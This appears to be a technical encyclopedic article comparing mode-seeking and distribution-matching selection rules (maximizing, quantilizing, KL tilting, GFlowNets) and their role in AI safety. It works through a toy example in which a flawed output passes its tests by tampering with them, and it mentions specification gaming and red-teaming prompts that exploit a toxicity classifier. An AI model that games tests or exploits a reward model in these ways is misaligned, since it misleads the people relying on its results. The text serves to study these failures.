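# Maximizing, Quantilizing and Sampling in Proportion to Reward: Mode-Seeking and Distribution-Matching Objectives in AI Safety

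## Scores, base distributions and the ways of choosing among outputs

Maximizing, quantilizing and sampling in proportion to reward are ways of using a score to choose among an AI system's possible outputs. The outputs may be answers to a question, plans for a robot, or test inputs intended to make another system fail. Some of these rules are mode-seeking, which means they concentrate on the best-scoring outputs, often on a single one. Others are distribution-matching and aim to produce each output with a prescribed probability, so that good but less common outputs still appear. Developers use both kinds to train models and to pick from a finished list of candidates.

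The difference matters to AI safety because scores are imperfect, and a rule that always picks the highest-scoring output will select outputs that the score overrates. It also matters in testing, where an engineer may need either a system's worst failure or an accurate picture of all the ways it fails.

### The common setting

Every rule here starts from a set of possible outputs. For a chatbot, the set is every text the model could write in reply to a given prompt. The base distribution gives each output's probability before any selection. It may come from a pretrained language model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained on rewards, or from a record of what human demonstrators do. The proxy reward is the score a developer uses to select outputs or train the model. The true value is how good an output is by the standard people care about. The proxy reward only approximates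 the true value, because usually nobody can write that standard down in full.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, formalizes this setting for an agent that learns from human demonstrations. The agent receives an explicit reward U for each action and a distribution D over the demonstrators' actions. Its real performance is U + I, where the implicit reward I, which the agent doesn't know, covers everything the designer wants but left out of U. Carey uses the term "specification gaming" for actions that score well on U but badly on U + I. In one of Carey's examples, an agent playing the boat-racing game Coastrunners learned to maximize its score by circling through a single boost instead of finishing the race.

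### Probability mass, modes, entropy and KL divergence

The probability mass of an output or group of outputs is its share of the total probability, which is always 1. If a model writes one sentence 2% of the time and another 3% of the time, the two together have a mass of 0.05. The top tenth of a base distribution means a tenth of its mass, which may cover very few outputs or very many.

A mode is a region of outputs with high probability or high reward, separate from other such regions. A geometry problem might have one family of solutions that uses coordinates and another that uses similar triangles. The families form two modes because small changes of wording keep a solution in its family, while mixing the two produces a solution that makes no sense and scores badly.

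Entropy measures how widely a distribution p spreads its mass:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

The sum runs over all outputs x, and using natural logarithms gives the entropy in nats. A system that always produces the same output has an entropy of 0. One that chooses evenly among five outputs has an entropy of ln 5, or about 1.61 nats, the maximum for five outputs.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution P is from another, Q:

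KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)]

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average, over samples from P, of the logarithm of how many times more likely P makes each output than Q does. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it depends on their order. If P is a trick coin that always lands heads and Q is a fair coin, KL(P‖Q) is ln 2, about 0.69 nats, but KL(Q‖P) is infinite because the fair coin sometimes lands tails and the trick coin never does. When a model approximates a target distribution, the reverse KL averages over the model's samples and the forward KL averages over the target's. The choice can affect how many of the target's modes a limited model covers.

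### Four rules

Here p(x) is the base probability of an output x, r(x) is its proxy reward, and s(x) is the probability that a rule selects it.

Maximizing takes the output with the highest proxy reward, whatever its base probability:

s(x) = 1 for the x with the largest r(x), and 0 for all others

Quantilizing ranks the outputs by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution's mass, and draws at random from what it has kept:

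s(x) = p(x)/q inside the top fraction, and 0 below it

If an output straddles the boundary, only the part of its probability mass above the boundary counts. Jessica Taylor proposed the rule at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, *New paper* (2015), suggests a base distribution in which each action has the probability that a human would take it. The result is a compromise between a human and a maximizer, and the fraction q determines how close it is to each. As Carey notes, a quantilizer with q = 1 reproduces the demonstrations, while one with q close to zero picks the best-scoring action in them.

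Tilting keeps every output in play but shifts mass toward those with high rewards:

s(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/beta) / Z

Z is the sum of p(x) · exp(r(x)/beta) over all outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The positive number beta is the temperature. When beta is very large, the tilted distribution is almost the same as the base distribution. As beta falls toward zero, the rule approaches maximizing r(x) among the outputs that have nonzero probability under the base distribution.

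Reward-proportional sampling needs a positive reward and, in its plain form, no base distribution:

s(x) = r(x) / Σ r(x′)

In *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021), Bengio, Jain and colleagues introduced the GFlowNet, a method for this purpose that trains a policy to build an object, such as a molecule, step by step. Their motivating case was drug discovery, where a score that is easy to compute stands in for a laboratory test. A policy that maximized this score would generate the same molecule over and over. Because the score may be wrong, they wanted a varied batch of high-scoring candidates.

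A common way of training language models also aims at the tilted distribution. The developer rewards the model for high scores and penalizes it for departing from the base distribution, so that training maximizes the average reward minus beta times KL(s‖p). *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that the optimal solution is exactly the tilted distribution. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. For any candidate s, the quantity that training maximizes equals beta · ln Z minus beta times the KL divergence of s from the tilted distribution. Since the first term is the same for every candidate and the divergence is zero only when s is the tilted distribution, that distribution is the unique optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as updating a belief,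 where the base distribution is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the updated belief.

*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* derives both tilting and quantilizing from one family of objectives, each of which is the average score minus a penalty for leaving the base distribution. The KL penalty averages the logarithm of s(x)/p(x) over the selected outputs and leads to tilting. Penalizing the largest such ratio leads to quantilizing. A tilted distribution can therefore make a few outputs much more likely than they were under the base distribution, as long as the average log ratio stays low enough, whereas a quantilizer raises no output's probability by more than a factor of 1/q.

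### Five outputs, one of them flawed

Suppose a system has five possible outputs, A to E, with base probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.049 and 0.001 and proxy rewards 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. E is a flawed output whose proxy reward is too high, such as a program that passes its tests by tampering with them. It does 100 units of harm, and the other four do none. The expected harm of one draw from the base distribution is therefore 0.1.

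Maximizing picks E every time. A 0.1-quantilizer works down the ranking until it has collected a probability mass of 0.1. It takes all of E (0.001) and D (0.049), then 0.05 from C. Dividing these amounts by 0.1 gives the probability of choosing each output, which is 50% for C, 49% for D and 1% for E.

Tilting at beta = 1 multiplies E's base probability by exp(10), about 22,000, giving it a weight of 22.03. The other four weights add up to 9.26, so E's share of the total is 70%. At beta = 4, the factor for E is exp(2.5), about 12, and its share is 0.76%.

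Sampling in proportion to reward alone chooses E with probability 50%, because E has 10 of the 20 points of reward. If the sampler first multiplies each output's reward by its base probability, E's weight is 0.01 out of a total of 1.756, and the probability of choosing it is 0.57%.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Average proxy reward | KL from the base distribution (nats) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
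| Base distribution, no selection | 50% | 30% | 15% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 1.76 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Maximizing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 10 | 6.91 | 100 |
| Quantilizing, q = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 3.56 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Tilting, beta = 1 | 4.3% | 7.1% | 9.6% | 8.5% | 70.4% | 7.86 | 4.41 | 70.4 |
| Tilting, beta = 4 | 40.1% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 8.3% | 0.8% | 2.02 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Proportional to reward | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 50% | 6.5 | 3.16 | 50 |
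| Proportional to base probability × reward | 28.5% | 34.2% | 25.6% | 11.2% | 0.6% | 2.24 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

The high averages in the reward column come mostly from E, so a developer who watched only the proxy reward would prefer the rules that do the most harm. The quantilizer doubles the base distribution's average reward, but its expected harm is 1, which is ten times the base level and the maximum possible with q = 0.1. These results don't rank the rules in general, because the low harm of the gentler rules depends on E being rare in the base distribution. If E made up half of the base distribution, the 0.1-quantilizer would choose it every time.

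The settings matter as much as the choice of rule. Cutting q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises E's share from 1% to 10%. Lowering the temperature, beta, changes E's share far more abruptly. The share is 0.8% at beta = 4, about 5% at beta = 2, 70% at beta = 1 and over 99.9% at beta = 0.5. GX-Chen and colleagues show that two outputs are equally likely after tilting when the difference in their rewards equals beta times the difference in the logarithms of their base probabilities. For A and E this happens at beta = 9/ln 500, or about 1.45. Below that value, E's higher reward outweighs its rarity. Temperatures used in practice can be much lower, and GX-Chen and colleagues cite 0.001 as a common value. At that temperature, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two outputs with equal base probability more than 10^43 times likelier than the other.

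### What "in proportion to reward" leaves open

The phrase "sampling in proportion to reward" fits several rows of the table, in which E's probability ranges from under 1% to 70%. It doesn't define a specific rule without a base distribution and a temperature. Researchers also often use it to mean sampling in proportion to the exponential of the reward, which adds further readings. For example, sampling in proportion to exp(r(x)/4) gives E a probability of 61% with no base distribution and 0.76% with the base distribution.

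Recent work on language models moves between these readings. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains models to find varied solutions to mathematics and coding problems. It first describes a target proportional to exp(beta · r), with no base distribution, then multiplies it by the pretrained model's probabilities before training. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later method of the same type, also writes the target without the pretrained model. However, apart from a correction for answer length, the solution that its training loss would reach includes the pretrained model's probabilities. Including them makes a large difference for someone worried about flawed outputs, because the pretrained model's low probability for an odd output lowers that output's probability in the target.

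The symbol beta can also be confusing. Both of these papers multiply the reward by beta instead of dividing by it, so their beta is an inverse temperature, and a large value means strong selection. The value of 15 that Zhu and colleagues use corresponds to a temperature of 1/15 in the convention here. How strongly a given temperature selects also depends on the scale of the rewards. Zhu and colleagues first convert the rewards within each group of sampled answers to standard deviations from the group's average. Under tilting, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the temperature, while adding a constant to every reward has no effect. Under plain reward-proportional sampling, doubling the rewards in the example changes nothing, but adding 10 to each of them cuts E's share from 50% to 29%. Quantilizing uses only the ranking of the rewards, so neither change affects it.

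Some methods have more than one control. Bengio and colleagues point out that a power of the reward can make the sampler more or less selective, and squaring the rewards in the example would lift E from 50% to 77%. In Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, the outputs are prompts meant to draw toxic replies from a chatbot, and the reward is a product of two factors:

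R(x) = exp((1/beta) · average log-probability that the reply is toxic) · p(x)^(1/gamma)

The probability of toxicity comes from a classifier applied to the chatbot's replies, and p(x) is the probability of the prompt under a pretrained model. A second temperature, gamma, controls the weight of the base distribution, which has full weight at gamma = 1 and less influence as gamma grows. Lee and colleagues found it hard to balance beta and gamma. The attacking model would tend to write unnatural prompts that merely exploit the classifier if beta was too small, and natural prompts that don't provoke toxic replies if gamma was too small.

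Leaving out the base distribution amounts to treating all outputs as equally likely before reward is considered, including, for text, every string of gibberish. It also makes the result depend on what counts as one output. A program can assemble the same molecule in many orders, and Bengio and colleagues prove that a sampler which treats each order as a separate output favors a molecule in proportion to the number of ways to build it. Larger molecules then become exponentially more likely for reasons unrelated to their reward. Bengio and colleagues' GFlowNet corrects for this by adding up all the routes to the same molecule.

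### Answers, plans, attacks and failures

The same choice arises whatever is being sought. The target may be a good answer, as in the work on mathematics problems, an attack, as in the work of Lee and colleagues, or a plan, as in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, where the tilted distribution covers an agent's whole course of action. It may also be a failure of a system such as an autonomous vehicle, where the outputs are sequences of disturbances and the base distribution describes how often each sequence occurs in operation. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* lists three possible goals: finding any failure at all, finding the most likely failure, or estimating the probability that some failure occurs. Finding the most likely failure is a maximizing problem. To get the full range of failures, one can set the reward to 1 for sequences that end in failure and 0 for the rest, then sample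 in proportion to base probability times reward. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, write this failure distribution as f(x)p(x)/μ, where f(x) is the 0-or-1 reward, p(x) is the base probability, and μ, the normalizing constant, is the overall probability of failure. According to *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023), methods that search for a single failure tend to find the most extreme or the most likely one, and so miss the other ways the same vehicle can crash.

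## What makes an objective mode-seeking

A method can be mode-seeking for two reasons. The target distribution may put nearly all of its mass on one mode, so that even perfect training would give a narrow result. Or the target may be varied, but the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) may let a model leave out part of it. To broaden a narrow target, the developer has to change the rewards, the temperature or the base distribution. If the target is varied but the trained model's outputs are not, the developer has to change the loss, the model or the training samples.

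### From a penalized reward to a target distribution

The usual objective for training language models, the average reward minus a KL penalty, contains both a target and a loss, and a short derivation separates them. Let s be the model's distribution, p the base distribution and r the proxy reward. The objective is then:

J(s) = Σ s(x) r(x) − beta · Σ s(x) ln [s(x)/p(x)]

Because r(x) equals beta · ln exp(r(x)/beta), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

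J(s) = −beta · Σ s(x) ln [s(x) / (p(x) exp(r(x)/beta))]

The denominator is the tilted distribution before normalization. If t is the tilted distribution, the denominator equals Z · t(x), and Z comes out of the sum as a constant:

J(s) = beta · ln Z − beta · KL(s‖t)

Since Z is fixed, maximizing J means minimizing KL(s‖t), the reverse KL to the tilted distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the gradient of J is −beta times the gradient of this reverse KL, so an exact gradient step that raises the penalized reward also moves the model toward the tilted distribution.

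The identity also shows how little J falls when a model drops a mode. In the earlier example with five outputs, the tilted distribution at beta = 1 reaches the maximum J, ln Z = 3.44. Always choosing the flawed output E gives 10 − 6.91 = 3.09, only 0.35 less, even though the model never produces the other four outputs. In general, a model that reproduces one mode perfectly and omits the rest has a reverse KL of ln(1/m), where m is that mode's share of the target. If the target has two equal modes, the reverse KL is 0.69 nats. Since J multiplies the divergence by beta, dropping one of these modes at beta = 0.001 lowers J by about 0.0007 units of reward, which a developer would hardly notice on the training curve.

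Some developers add an entropy bonus with weight eta. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, the target is then proportional to p(x)^(beta/(beta + eta)) · exp(r(x)/(beta + eta)), so the bonus flattens the base distribution and reduces the influence of the reward. *Beyond RLHF* (2025), a theoretical study of training on human preferences, argues that the usual objective needs such a term. Statisticians normally relax a penalty as data accumulates, but relaxing this one by lowering beta toward zero makes the optimum of the penalized reward deterministic, which is undesirable in a language model. Keeping beta above zero avoids this but hinders learning.

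### One bell curve and two clusters

The textbook account explains mode-seeking by the direction of the KL divergence. Suppose the target is an equal mixture of two bell curves (Gaussian distributions), centered on −4 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. A model that can represent only one bell curve cannot match this target, and its best fit depends on which direction of the KL divergence training minimizes.

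Reverse KL averages ln [s(x)/t(x)] over the model's own samples. Samples in the gap between the clusters greatly increase this average, because the target gives them almost no probability. A cluster that the model never samples from adds nothing to the average. The best fit therefore covers one cluster and leaves out the other.

Forward KL averages ln [t(x)/s(x)] over samples from the target, so it becomes very large if the model assigns very low probability to any substantial part of the target. The best fit has the same mean and variance as the whole target, so it is centered on 0 with a standard deviation of about 4.1.

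| Fitted curve | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, on one cluster (mean 4, standard deviation 1) | 0.69 | 15.3 |
| Broad, over both clusters (mean 0, standard deviation 4.1) | 2.1 | 0.72 |

Neither curve is a good model. The narrow one misses half of the target, and 37% of the broad one's samples fall between −2 and 2, where the target has about 2% of its mass. If the clusters were two ways of solving a programming problem, many of those samples would mix the two and fail to run.

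### Models that can represent the target

The trade-off arises because a single bell curve is too simple to match a target with two modes. If the model can represent the target and training finds the optimum, both divergences fall to zero and produce the same distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this by replacing the bell curve with a table of separately adjustable probabilities, which fits both modes under either divergence. They also count large pretrained models as flexible.

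Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, describe a setting in which the textbook labels are the wrong way round. A model has learned an old behavior and is now learning a new one, and it can represent both. The ideal result keeps a share a of the old behavior, and w is the share the model actually keeps. If the two behaviors never produce the same output and the model already reproduces each correctly, the reverse KL to the ideal mixture is

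w ln (w/a) + (1 − w) ln [(1 − w)/(1 − a)]

This is zero only at w = a, so minimizing it preserves the old behavior in the right proportion. Fine-tuning only on examples of the new behavior minimizes a forward KL, which here equals ln [1/(1 − w)] and is smallest at w = 0, where the old behavior is gone. The target doesn't include the old behavior, so minimizing this supposedly mass-covering divergence removes that mode. If a fraction of the training data shows the old behavior, the optimal w is that fraction.

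*Beyond RLHF* gives a related guarantee that a model trained with a reverse-KL objective on n human comparisons approaches the ideal model in forward KL, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The proof assumes that the set of candidate models contains the ideal one, and that each candidate's log-probabilities stay within a fixed distance of their average. The second assumption rules out the near-zero probabilities that make forward KL very large, but a real network isn't guaranteed to satisfy it.

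### What the tilted target contains

If a flexible model can reach its target, the next thing to examine is the target itself. The normalizing constant cancels when one compares two outputs x and y, which gives GX-Chen and colleagues their main tool:

ln [t(x)/t(y)] = ln [p(x)/p(y)] + [r(x) − r(y)]/beta

When two outputs have the same base probability, the ratio of their final probabilities depends only on the difference in their rewards and grows exponentially with it. This is why a gap of 0.1 at beta = 0.001 produces the factor of about 10^43 mentioned earlier. At that temperature, the two probabilities stay within a factor of ten of each other only if the rewards differ by no more than 0.0023. Few learned reward models are accurate enough to make such a small difference meaningful.

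When two outputs have the same reward, the second term disappears and they keep their base ratio at every value of beta. Equal rewards are standard in mathematics and coding, where a correct answer typically earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If one correct proof is a hundred times as likely as another under the base model, it is also a hundred times as likely under the tilted distribution. Changing beta affects how often the model is right, but not this ratio.

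GX-Chen and colleagues also tested the crossover described earlier, the value of beta at which a rarer output with a higher reward becomes as likely as a common one. They used a set of 100 outputs with two good modes. One had a reward of 0.75 and a log base probability of −4.05, and the other had a reward of 1.0 and a log base probability of −5.95. The formula puts the crossover at 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. In their experiment, the common mode was still more likely at beta = 0.15, but the higher-reward mode was more likely at 0.10. Both modes have substantial probability only in a limited range of beta. By the formula, the higher-reward mode is about 1.8 times as likely as the other at beta = 0.10 and about ten billion times as likely at 0.01.

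It might seem that a forward-KL penalty would protect variety. The developer would then maximize the average reward minus beta · KL(p‖s), with the base distribution in first place. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this changes the target:

s(x) = beta · p(x) / (Λ − r(x))

Here Λ is a number above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities add up to 1. Outputs with equal rewards still keep their base ratio. The penalty averages over samples from the base distribution, so making a common output rare increases it a lot, while making a rare output common adds almost nothing to it directly. In the five-output example at beta = 4, the flawed output E has a probability of 0.76% under the tilted distribution and 51% under the forward-KL solution. Unlike tilting, the forward-KL solution can even give probability to outputs that the base distribution never produces, if their reward is higher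 than that of anything it does produce.

Adding a forward-KL penalty also does not make training minimize a forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues prove this by contradiction. They suppose that the gradient of the penalized reward is the gradient of KL(h‖s) for some fixed target h, and solve for h. The solution depends on the model's current distribution s, so h changes whenever the model does, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward. Minimizing the forward KL to the tilted distribution would mean fine-tuning the model on samples from that distribution, which generally can't be obtained. Methods that generate many answers and train on the high-scoring ones can be understood as an approximation of this.

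A revised version of the work, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), states more precisely that the choice of penalty sets both the shape of the target distribution and the divergence that training implicitly minimizes. At common settings, both penalties tend to give targets that concentrate on a single region of high reward.

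### How closely training follows the target

These results describe the optimum, which real training runs rarely reach. The 100-output experiments ran for 3,000 steps with 32 samples each, enough to try every output hundreds of times from a uniform start. A language model can try only a tiny fraction of its possible answers. It also starts from the base distribution, so a run that stops early may keep some variety that the optimum lacks.

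Training can also lose variety that the target contains. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for any valid answer. Since the rewards are equal, the target keeps the base model's ratio, which favored 1. Across a range of temperatures and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer. Most of these ended on 1, but the rest ended on 2 even though the target favored 1, so a narrow optimum cannot fully explain the collapse.

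Sampling noise is a likely contributor. Reinforcement learning updates a model using outputs it has just generated, so an update can't reinforce a mode that is missing from the batch. A mode with 1% of the model's mass is absent from about half of all batches of 64. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan call this "old-mode starvation" and note that it can have the same effect as training on new data alone, even though the reverse-KL optimum keeps both the old and new behaviors. To prevent this, they mix in stored examples of the old behavior with bounded corrective weights, which leaves the optimum unchanged.

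An objective's optimum still matters when training stops before reaching it. GX-Chen and colleagues changed the rewards so that the optimum would spread probability evenly over all good outputs, and the models they trained this way generally kept more variety without losing quality.

### Trajectory balance and GFlowNets

GFlowNets, the step-by-step samplers introduced earlier, owe their reputation for variety to a target proportional to the reward. The most common way to train them comes from Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*. A trajectory τ is one complete series of building steps, ending in an object x. Training involves three components:

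- a forward policy P_F, which gives the probability of each building step;
- a backward policy P_B, which gives the probability of each step when taking a finished object apart;
- a single number Z, which estimates the sum of the rewards of all objects.

For each sampled trajectory, the trajectory-balance loss is

L(τ) = (ln [Z · P_F(τ) / (R(x) · P_B(τ|x))])²

P_F(τ) is the product of the forward probabilities along the trajectory, P_B(τ|x) is the product of the backward ones, and R(x) is the positive reward. If the loss is zero for every trajectory, then Z · P_F(τ) = R(x) · P_B(τ|x). Summing this equation over all trajectories that end in x gives Z times the probability of producing x on the left and R(x) on the right, because the backward probabilities add up to 1. The sampler therefore produces x with probability R(x)/Z. These probabilities also add up to 1 across all x, so Z is the total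 reward.

For example, suppose Z is 10 and two routes lead to a molecule with a reward of 3. If the backward policy assigns them equal probability, each route must have a forward probability of 0.15, and the molecule appears 30% of the time, as it would with a single route.

Earlier GFlowNet losses compared the flow of probability into and out of one partial object at a time, so information about the final reward spread slowly back through long series of steps. The trajectory-balance loss connects the whole series directly to the reward. Whitammer and colleagues trained the logarithm of Z together with the policies and found that a higher learning rate for the logarithm helped.

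Text is simpler because a model that writes from left to right can reach a given sentence by only one route, so P_B is always 1 and the loss becomes (ln [Z · s(x)/R(x)])². The target is then the same as in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds the policy's entropy to its average reward. With ln R(x) as the reward and an entropy weight of 1, the maximum-entropy objective equals ln Z minus the reverse KL to R(x)/Z. If the developer sets R(x) to p(x) · exp(r(x)/beta), a GFlowNet for text has the same target as ordinary training with a KL penalty.

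In *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, Tiapkin and Naumov (2023) change the reward and the entropy term to extend the equivalence to objects that can be built by many routes. They also find that standard algorithms for entropy-regularized reinforcement learning can compete with specialized GFlowNet losses, contrary to earlier reports. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) notes that the equivalence holds when the backward policy is fixed.

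The trajectory-balance loss used to train GFlowNets is also less distinct from the reverse KL than it appears. In *GFlowNets and variational inference*, Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022) prove that when a GFlowNet trains on its own samples, the average gradient of this loss for the forward policy is twice the gradient of the reverse KL. For text, differentiating the squared logarithm gives 2 · ln [Z · s(x)/R(x)] times the gradient of ln s(x). Averaged over the model's own samples, this is twice the reverse-KL gradient, and Z drops out because the gradient of ln s(x) averages to zero. The learned value of Z reduces noise in the updates without changing their average direction.

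### Which policy supplies the training samples

The difference matters in practice when training uses samples from another source, such as a more random version of the model or a store of earlier outputs (off-policy training), instead of the model's own current samples (on-policy training). The trajectory-balance loss is zero at the target whichever policy supplies the samples, so the optimum stays the same as long as those samples can include every trajectory. The reverse-KL gradient is an average over the model's own samples, so each sample from elsewhere must be weighted by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the sampling policy. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) explains that these weights usually make the gradient very noisy, and that trajectory balance doesn't need them.

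The experiments in *GFlowNets and variational inference* show how much this can matter. One task was to sample diagrams of cause and effect in proportion to their probability given a dataset. With five variables there are about 29,000 possible diagrams, few enough for the researchers to compute the target distribution exactly. They measured the remaining error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL that is zero when two distributions are identical.

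| Training method | Error with 3 variables | Error with 5 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance, off-policy | 0.0000004 | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.277 |
| Reverse KL, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.306 |
| Reverse KL, off-policy with weights | 0.014 | 0.656 |

The target was the same in every row. The two on-policy methods gave similar results, as the theorem implies. With exploratory samples, the trajectory-balance loss did about 500 times better on five variables, while the weighted version of reverse KL did worse than no exploration. In this experiment, then, variety was missing largely because of a lack of exploration.

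A second task used a 128 by 128 grid with four regions of high reward near the corners and very little reward between them. Forward KL found all four regions quickly but modeled them imprecisely, whereas methods based on reverse KL could reach a low loss without finding them all. Trajectory balance found all four and modeled them accurately, and exploratory sampling made it much faster. The backward policy was also learned in this task, so on-policy trajectory balance and reverse KL were no longer equivalent.

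*Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) gives an upper bound on the sum of the forward and reverse KL between the sampler and its target. The bound is a constant times the square root of the training loss multiplied by a coverage factor, which grows as training samples some parts of the trajectory space less often. A small loss on the sampled trajectories therefore guarantees little if the samples rarely include some of the trajectories that lead to high reward.

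A developer can also keep the same optimum but change how strongly the loss penalizes missing outputs. *f-Trajectory Balance* (Fawkes and Hartford, 2026) starts from the log ratio Δ = ln s(x) − ln t(x), which is negative when the model makes an output too rare. On-policy, the loss Δ²/2 gives the reverse-KL gradient, and the loss exp(−Δ) + Δ − 1 gives the forward-KL gradient. Both losses are smallest when the model matches the target, and they remain valid off-policy if the samples cover the target.

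The squared loss penalizes errors in both directions equally, while the forward-KL loss penalizes making an output too rare much more than making it too common. If the model makes an output a thousand times too rare or too common, the squared loss is about 24. The forward-KL loss is about 992 when the output is too rare and about 6 when it is too common. On a grid task of the same type, Fawkes and Hartford found that training with the forward-KL loss discovered more modes than training with the squared loss. Their mode-covering losses also led to higher entropy in molecule design and language-model training.

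Developers already use variants of the squared loss to train large language models. Fawkes and Hartford identify one in the training of Moonshot AI's Kimi K1.5 and K2. Each prompt has its own normalizing constant Z, which such methods can estimate from the batch of answers to that prompt. The Kimi version uses the batch's average reward as a shortcut. It also uses a recent version of the model as the base distribution, so its target changes during training.

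### When the code applies a different penalty

All of this assumes that the software optimizes the formula its developers wrote down. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found that several open-source projects and papers don't do so. Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so programs estimate the KL penalty from samples. Three estimates are common:

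- K1 = ln [s(x)/p(x)]
- K2 = ½ (ln [s(x)/p(x)])²
- K3 = p(x)/s(x) − 1 + ln [s(x)/p(x)]

On samples from the model, K1 and K3 both average to exactly KL(s‖p), and K3 usually has less noise. But both give the wrong gradient when a programmer adds them to the loss and lets the software differentiate them. Automatic differentiation works out how the estimate changes for a fixed set of samples, but ignores that changing the model also changes which samples appear. As a result, the gradient of K1 averages to zero, so it adds noise but no penalty. K3 gives the gradient of the forward penalty KL(p‖s), because it is Fawkes and Hartford's forward-KL loss with the base distribution in place of the target. K2 is a biased estimate of the divergence but gives the correct gradient for KL(s‖p).

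For the five-output example, these choices lead to very different optima:

| How the estimate enters training | Penalty actually applied | Probability of flawed output E at beta = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| K2 in the loss, or K1 subtracted from the reward | KL(s‖p), as intended | 0.76% |
| K3 in the loss | KL(p‖s) | 51% |
| K1 in the loss | None, on average | 100% |

Tang and Munos confirmed the shift in small experiments, where training with K3 in the loss converged to the forward-penalty solution instead of the tilted distribution. They call KL(p‖s) the "reverse" KL, the opposite of GX-Chen and colleagues' usage. The numbers in the table are exact only when each output is a single choice. A language model chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and programs usually apply the estimate to each token separately. This ignores how each token affects the divergence at later tokens, and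 with K3 the resulting gradient isn't the gradient of any divergence between whole texts.

The K3 version is widespread because GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, uses it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared the options by training two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Putting K1 in the loss made training unstable at several settings, and putting K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse. Training was stable with K3 in the loss, but K1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient for whole texts, produced better models. At beta = 0.05, its average relative advantage for the 7-billion-parameter model was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 16% and 4%.

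Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, accept that a penalty on whole texts matches the stated objective, but in practice they recommend a penalty on each token. They argue that the whole-text penalty doesn't help with long chains of reasoning, because it penalizes each token for the divergence of everything after it. They construct estimates of the per-token penalty whose values and gradients are both correct. With these estimates and a base distribution that slowly follows the model during training, a small reasoning model scored 53.9% on a set of olympiad problems, against 50.8% with GRPO. This comparison changes both the estimate and the base distribution, so it cannot settle which level of penalty is better. Moving the base distribution also means that training no longer has a fixed target, because the tilted distribution moves with it.

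## Loss of variety in language models trained on rewards

Developers train language models on rewards in two common ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained on the reward model's scores. In reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for example against the known solution to a mathematics problem. Both methods tend to reduce the variety of a model's answers, although the size of the effect depends on how researchers measure variety.

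### What the measurements show

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) compares RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, on summarization and instruction following. The RLHF models performed better on unfamiliar inputs, but their answers to any one prompt were much less varied. On some measures, even their answers to different prompts were more alike, which suggests a uniform style.

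GX-Chen and colleagues ran a more recent comparison on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model. They trained it on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, using a learned reward model. They tested it on separate prompts and scored the answers with a second reward model. Two of the methods, GRPO and RLOO, are standard algorithms that compare each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. MARA is a remedy described below.

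| Model | Test reward | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Functionally distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Variety of meaning fell by about 12% under GRPO. The number of functionally distinct answers changed little relative to the standard errors of about 0.25, and the variety of word sequences rose. A developer who measured only the variety of word sequences would conclude that ordinary reward training had made the model more varied.

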